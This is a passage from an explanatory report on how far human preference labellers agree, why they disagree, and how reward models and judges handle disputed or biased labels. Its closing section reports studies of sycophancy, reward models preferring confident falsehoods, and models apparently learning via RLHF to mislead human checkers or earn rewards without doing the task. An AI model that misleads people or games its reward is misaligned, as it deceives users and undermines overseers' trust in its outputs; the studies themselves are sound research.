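| Put a small set of items in a precise order | Best–worst scaling |
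| Score thousands of items that are easy to judge alone | A slider, one item at a time |
| Decide whether outputs are good enough to use | Scores with written descriptions, given side by side if time allows |
| Train a reward model | Ratings and graded preferences together |

In Song and colleagues' study, the simple choice ordered 9 of 10 pairs of systems the same way as ordinary MQM, and the one exception was not statistically significant. It also produced more ties than either form of MQM, so it may miss small differences that error marking would find.

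The advice on reward models is less certain because it relies mainly on one dataset and one benchmark. RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better of two answers, so it can't show whether training partly on ratings makes a model better at detecting when both are bad. Such an improvement would be a strong reason to collect ratings.

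## How far do preference labellers agree, and what does it show?

In published studies, two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers prefer the same one about 60% to 80% of the time. But researchers report agreement in such different ways that a dataset with a kappa of 0.27 may not be much less reliable than one with a kappa of 0.89.

### Measured agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group had not taken OpenAI's screening test, so screening can't be the only reason for the agreement.

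At Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the rest of the data. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs.

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two crowd workers labelled each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement for MultiPref and recalculated it for HelpSteer2 from the individual labels, including those Nvidia had left out.

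| Data | Whose judgements | Possible answers | Agreement | Labels removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two training labellers | A ranking, ties allowed | 72.6% | None reported |
| InstructGPT | Two other labellers | A ranking, ties allowed | 77.3% | None reported |
| Anthropic, 2022 | A researcher and a crowd worker | A or B | About 63% | The weakest preferences |
| Yan and colleagues | In-house and outside annotators | A, B or the same | 70% | None reported |
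| MultiPref | Two of four labellers | Five grades, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 | None |
| HelpSteer2, recalculated | Two of three to five labellers | The difference between two ratings | Weighted kappa 0.389 | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two of three to five labellers | Six grades, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.489 | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The three closest labels | Six grades, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.878 | Outliers, disputed pairs and pairs with no overall winner |
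| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest labels | Six grades, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Outliers and disputed pairs |

The two highest figures describe only the labels that Nvidia kept. Agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.791 while Wang and colleagues and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to strict recruitment and quality control, and to the removal of outliers. Separating the effect of removing outliers from the effects of recruitment and quality control would require an agreement figure for the original labels.

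Kappa can also be low because nearly all the answers deserve the same mark. Most of HelpSteer2's answers were coherent, and agreement on their coherence was 0.169 at first and only 0.428 after all the filtering.

### Comparing these figures with WMT's

Between 2012 and 2016, WMT's average kappa between judges ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. If chance agreement is 50%, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 and the InstructGPT labellers' 72.6% to 0.45. That would put preference labellers about level with WMT's judges or slightly above them. But WMT's judges could call a tie, and many disagreements are between a tie and a winner.

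In the study by Yan and colleagues, the two groups gave the same answer for 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners for only 4.5%. In the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other didn't. Their other figures imply that when both groups chose a winner, they chose the same one about 92% of the time. Leaving out ties therefore raises kappa from about 0.55 to about 0.84, if all the possible answers are equally likely by chance.

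A fairer comparison is with the translation judges whom Vilar and colleagues studied in 2007, because they also chose between A, B and a tie:

| | Same answer | One tie, one winner | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, 2007 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chatbot answers, 2024 | 70% | 25.5% | 4.5% |

The chatbot annotators agreed more, but their pairs may have been easier. The 2007 figures also compare individuals, while those from 2024 compare groups.

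Weighted kappas are not comparable with WMT's either, because WMT's gave no credit for near misses. Suppose two labellers each use five grades equally often, and give a pair the same grade 40% of the time and neighbouring grades 60% of the time. Ordinary kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25. With quadratic weights, the average squared difference is 0.6 and the difference expected by chance is 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85. MultiPref's 0.268 is low even with credit for near misses, which suggests that its labellers often preferred opposite answers.

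### What agreement implies for a reward model

Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving this for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2, if labellers are right more often than wrong.

| Agreement | Accuracy of one labeller (p) | Accuracy of a majority of three |
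|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 77% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Labels with this much random error are still useful. Across many pairs, labellers usually choose the better answer, so the errors shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers but don't reverse it. Three labellers from a group with 63% agreement are together about as accurate as one from a group with 73%.

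A reward model can also match labellers' choices more often than labellers match one another's. If labellers are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would match 84% of their choices, while two labellers would agree only 73% of the time. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models matched 72.4% of choices by labellers in their training groups, which implies that they found the better answer about 83% of the time (0.83 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.72). They matched 69.6% of choices by the group left out, which implies about 79% if those labellers were equally accurate.

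The formula assumes both labellers are equally accurate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowd worker. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowd workers were right only 66% of the time, not 75%.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose everyone chooses the better answer in half the pairs, while the other half are so close that people choose at random. Agreement is 75%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.85, although the true average is 0.75. If people differ on the close pairs because of taste, those pairs have no correct answer, so p has no meaning for them.

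Shared mistakes cause a more serious error. Suppose that in 20% of pairs all labellers pick the worse answer because it is longer, while in the rest each labeller is right 84% of the time. Agreement rises from 73% to 78%, and the formula now gives an accuracy of 88%, although the labellers are right only 67% of the time.

### Why labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers where people might really want different things. They selected every pair on which labellers preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Labellers expressed strong preferences for each answer on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

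Random error alone could produce many split votes. Four labellers who each independently pick the better answer 84% of the time would fail to agree unanimously on half of all pairs. The researchers found better evidence of why labellers disagree by reading the answers. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

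| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
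| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and a user could reasonably prefer either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelling errors. Their estimates of each cause's share are rough, because the samples were small and they agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the pairs (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They may also have noticed some causes more easily than others. A difference in length is obvious, but a factual error may take research to find, so errors could be more common than the table suggests.

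### How reward models treat disputed pairs

The same researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One type learned to predict each answer's average rating in HelpSteer2. It gave the two answers scores 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for disputed pairs, and 1.34 for those where labellers strongly preferred opposite answers. The model therefore scored disputed pairs somewhat closer together than clear wins, but it scored the most disputed ones more like clear wins than like ties.

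Training on every label instead of the majority choice made a Bradley–Terry model less confident on MultiPref, lowering its average probability for the preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with high agreement. But the model was no better at identifying disputed pairs. The researchers treated a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement, and all the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

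A single score for each answer can't distinguish a pair that nobody feels strongly about from one that divides people. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and a variance for each answer. The model treats a difference in score of less than 0.5 as a tie. If A leads B by 1 point on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 69% of people prefer A and 7% prefer B. With the same lead and a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that 57% prefer A and 31% prefer B.

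This model scored 0.615 at identifying disputed pairs in MultiPref and 0.582 in HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices as well as the ordinary models did. A model that predicted how many people would give each rating reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest, so a developer who used either model to remove disputed pairs would miss many and remove some undisputed ones.

Language models used as judges also failed to reflect disagreement among labellers. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that labellers disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When labellers disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, it favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. An automatic test that uses such a judge could therefore penalise a chatbot for being cautious where people disagree.

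### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

Some disagreements may come from people who would choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were consistent in 17 of the 29 cases where their first preference was slight (58.6%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

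The task in this test was unusual because the answers differed in how they used remembered information about the user. But if other labellers are equally inconsistent, some of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 doesn't reflect stable differences in taste. Inconsistency and differences in taste are hard to separate when each person judges a pair only once.

The way labellers read also suggests that some labels are close calls. According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), labellers who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree, perhaps because they were undecided, but re-reading was more common among labellers who agreed.

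*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot that depends on what they happen to notice.

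The evidence comes from two datasets of scores. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Neither analysis used choices between two answers, so the evidence about preference labels is indirect.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had scored replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of the 136, the prompts or replies were not exactly the same, so different scores could have been reasonable. In an appendix, they report a rate of 54.9% at the same level of similarity, based on 43,933 pairs. The overall rate is therefore very uncertain.

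The researchers then examined 44 large differences in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same:

| Their explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
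| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason for such different scores, but there may have been a reason. People in PRISM scored several models' replies to their opening message together, so a plain greeting might have scored lower beside a warmer one. WMT's judges had the same trouble with rating scales in 2006.

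PluriHarms tested whether wording affected people's ratings. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that mentioned "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Three pairs are too few to estimate reliably how common such large differences are.

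The paper's claim about consequences is weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues report that more consistent annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that leaving out the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They measure inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a subject, such as child harm, with how much they vary within random groups of that person's ratings. But the ratings of someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones would also vary a lot. Ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which may partly explain why the people who seemed consistent also gave higher ratings.

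The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the appendix. There, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers used only the more consistent annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together would be about 19%. Some verdicts would change between any two groups of annotators, even equally consistent ones.

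The paper argues that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. It also argues that the errors do not average out, because inconsistent people leaned towards lower harm ratings, but this finding depends on the paper's disputed measure. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown how common these problems are in RLHF data generally, and whether removing inconsistent labels would produce better reward models.

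Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the disputed figures. They suggest giving each labeller 5% to 8% of items twice, preferably in different sessions. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% would cost another $250. The repeats would show how much of the disagreement between labellers also appears when the same labeller judges an item twice.

### When labellers share a mistake

Labellers may also share biases, which consistency checks miss. A preference for the first or second answer is the easiest to correct, because developers can randomise the order. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have come from stronger models more often, or may have been fresher in labellers' minds. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such bias.

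Length is harder to deal with, because longer answers are sometimes more useful. In 2024 Chatbot Arena's team estimated that length affected visitors' votes much more than headings, lists or bold text did. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was only 0.08. HelpSteer2 may have had better instructions or more careful labellers, but the two studies also measured different things. Labellers can favour longer answers on average and still disagree about how long a particular answer should be, as many did in the pairs that Zhang's team studied.

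Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested assertiveness more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors marked by crowd workers with those marked by experts. Crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, and overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. If most workers miss the same error because an answer sounds confident, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn to score such answers too highly.

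*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a test in which crowd workers compared truthful corrections of 266 common misconceptions with answers that endorsed them. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the truth but sometimes chose a convincing falsehood. The researchers had told them not to check facts, so labellers with a search engine might do better.

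A reward model can have the same weakness. Anthropic's 2022 model was confidently wrong on three pairs in a hand-written test set, each time scoring an impressive but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of these misleading answers stated that the United States has 270 presidential electors, when it has 538.

Training against such a reward model could make a chatbot's mistakes more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check models' answers about long passages or computer programs. RLHF did not make the models better at the tasks, but people approved their wrong answers more often afterward, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

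Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments. They concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and let models easily earn rewards without doing the task properly. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. So it remains uncertain whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Hosking's experiments and the sycophancy experiments do not depend on that claim, because both tested how people judged answers that the researchers had prepared.
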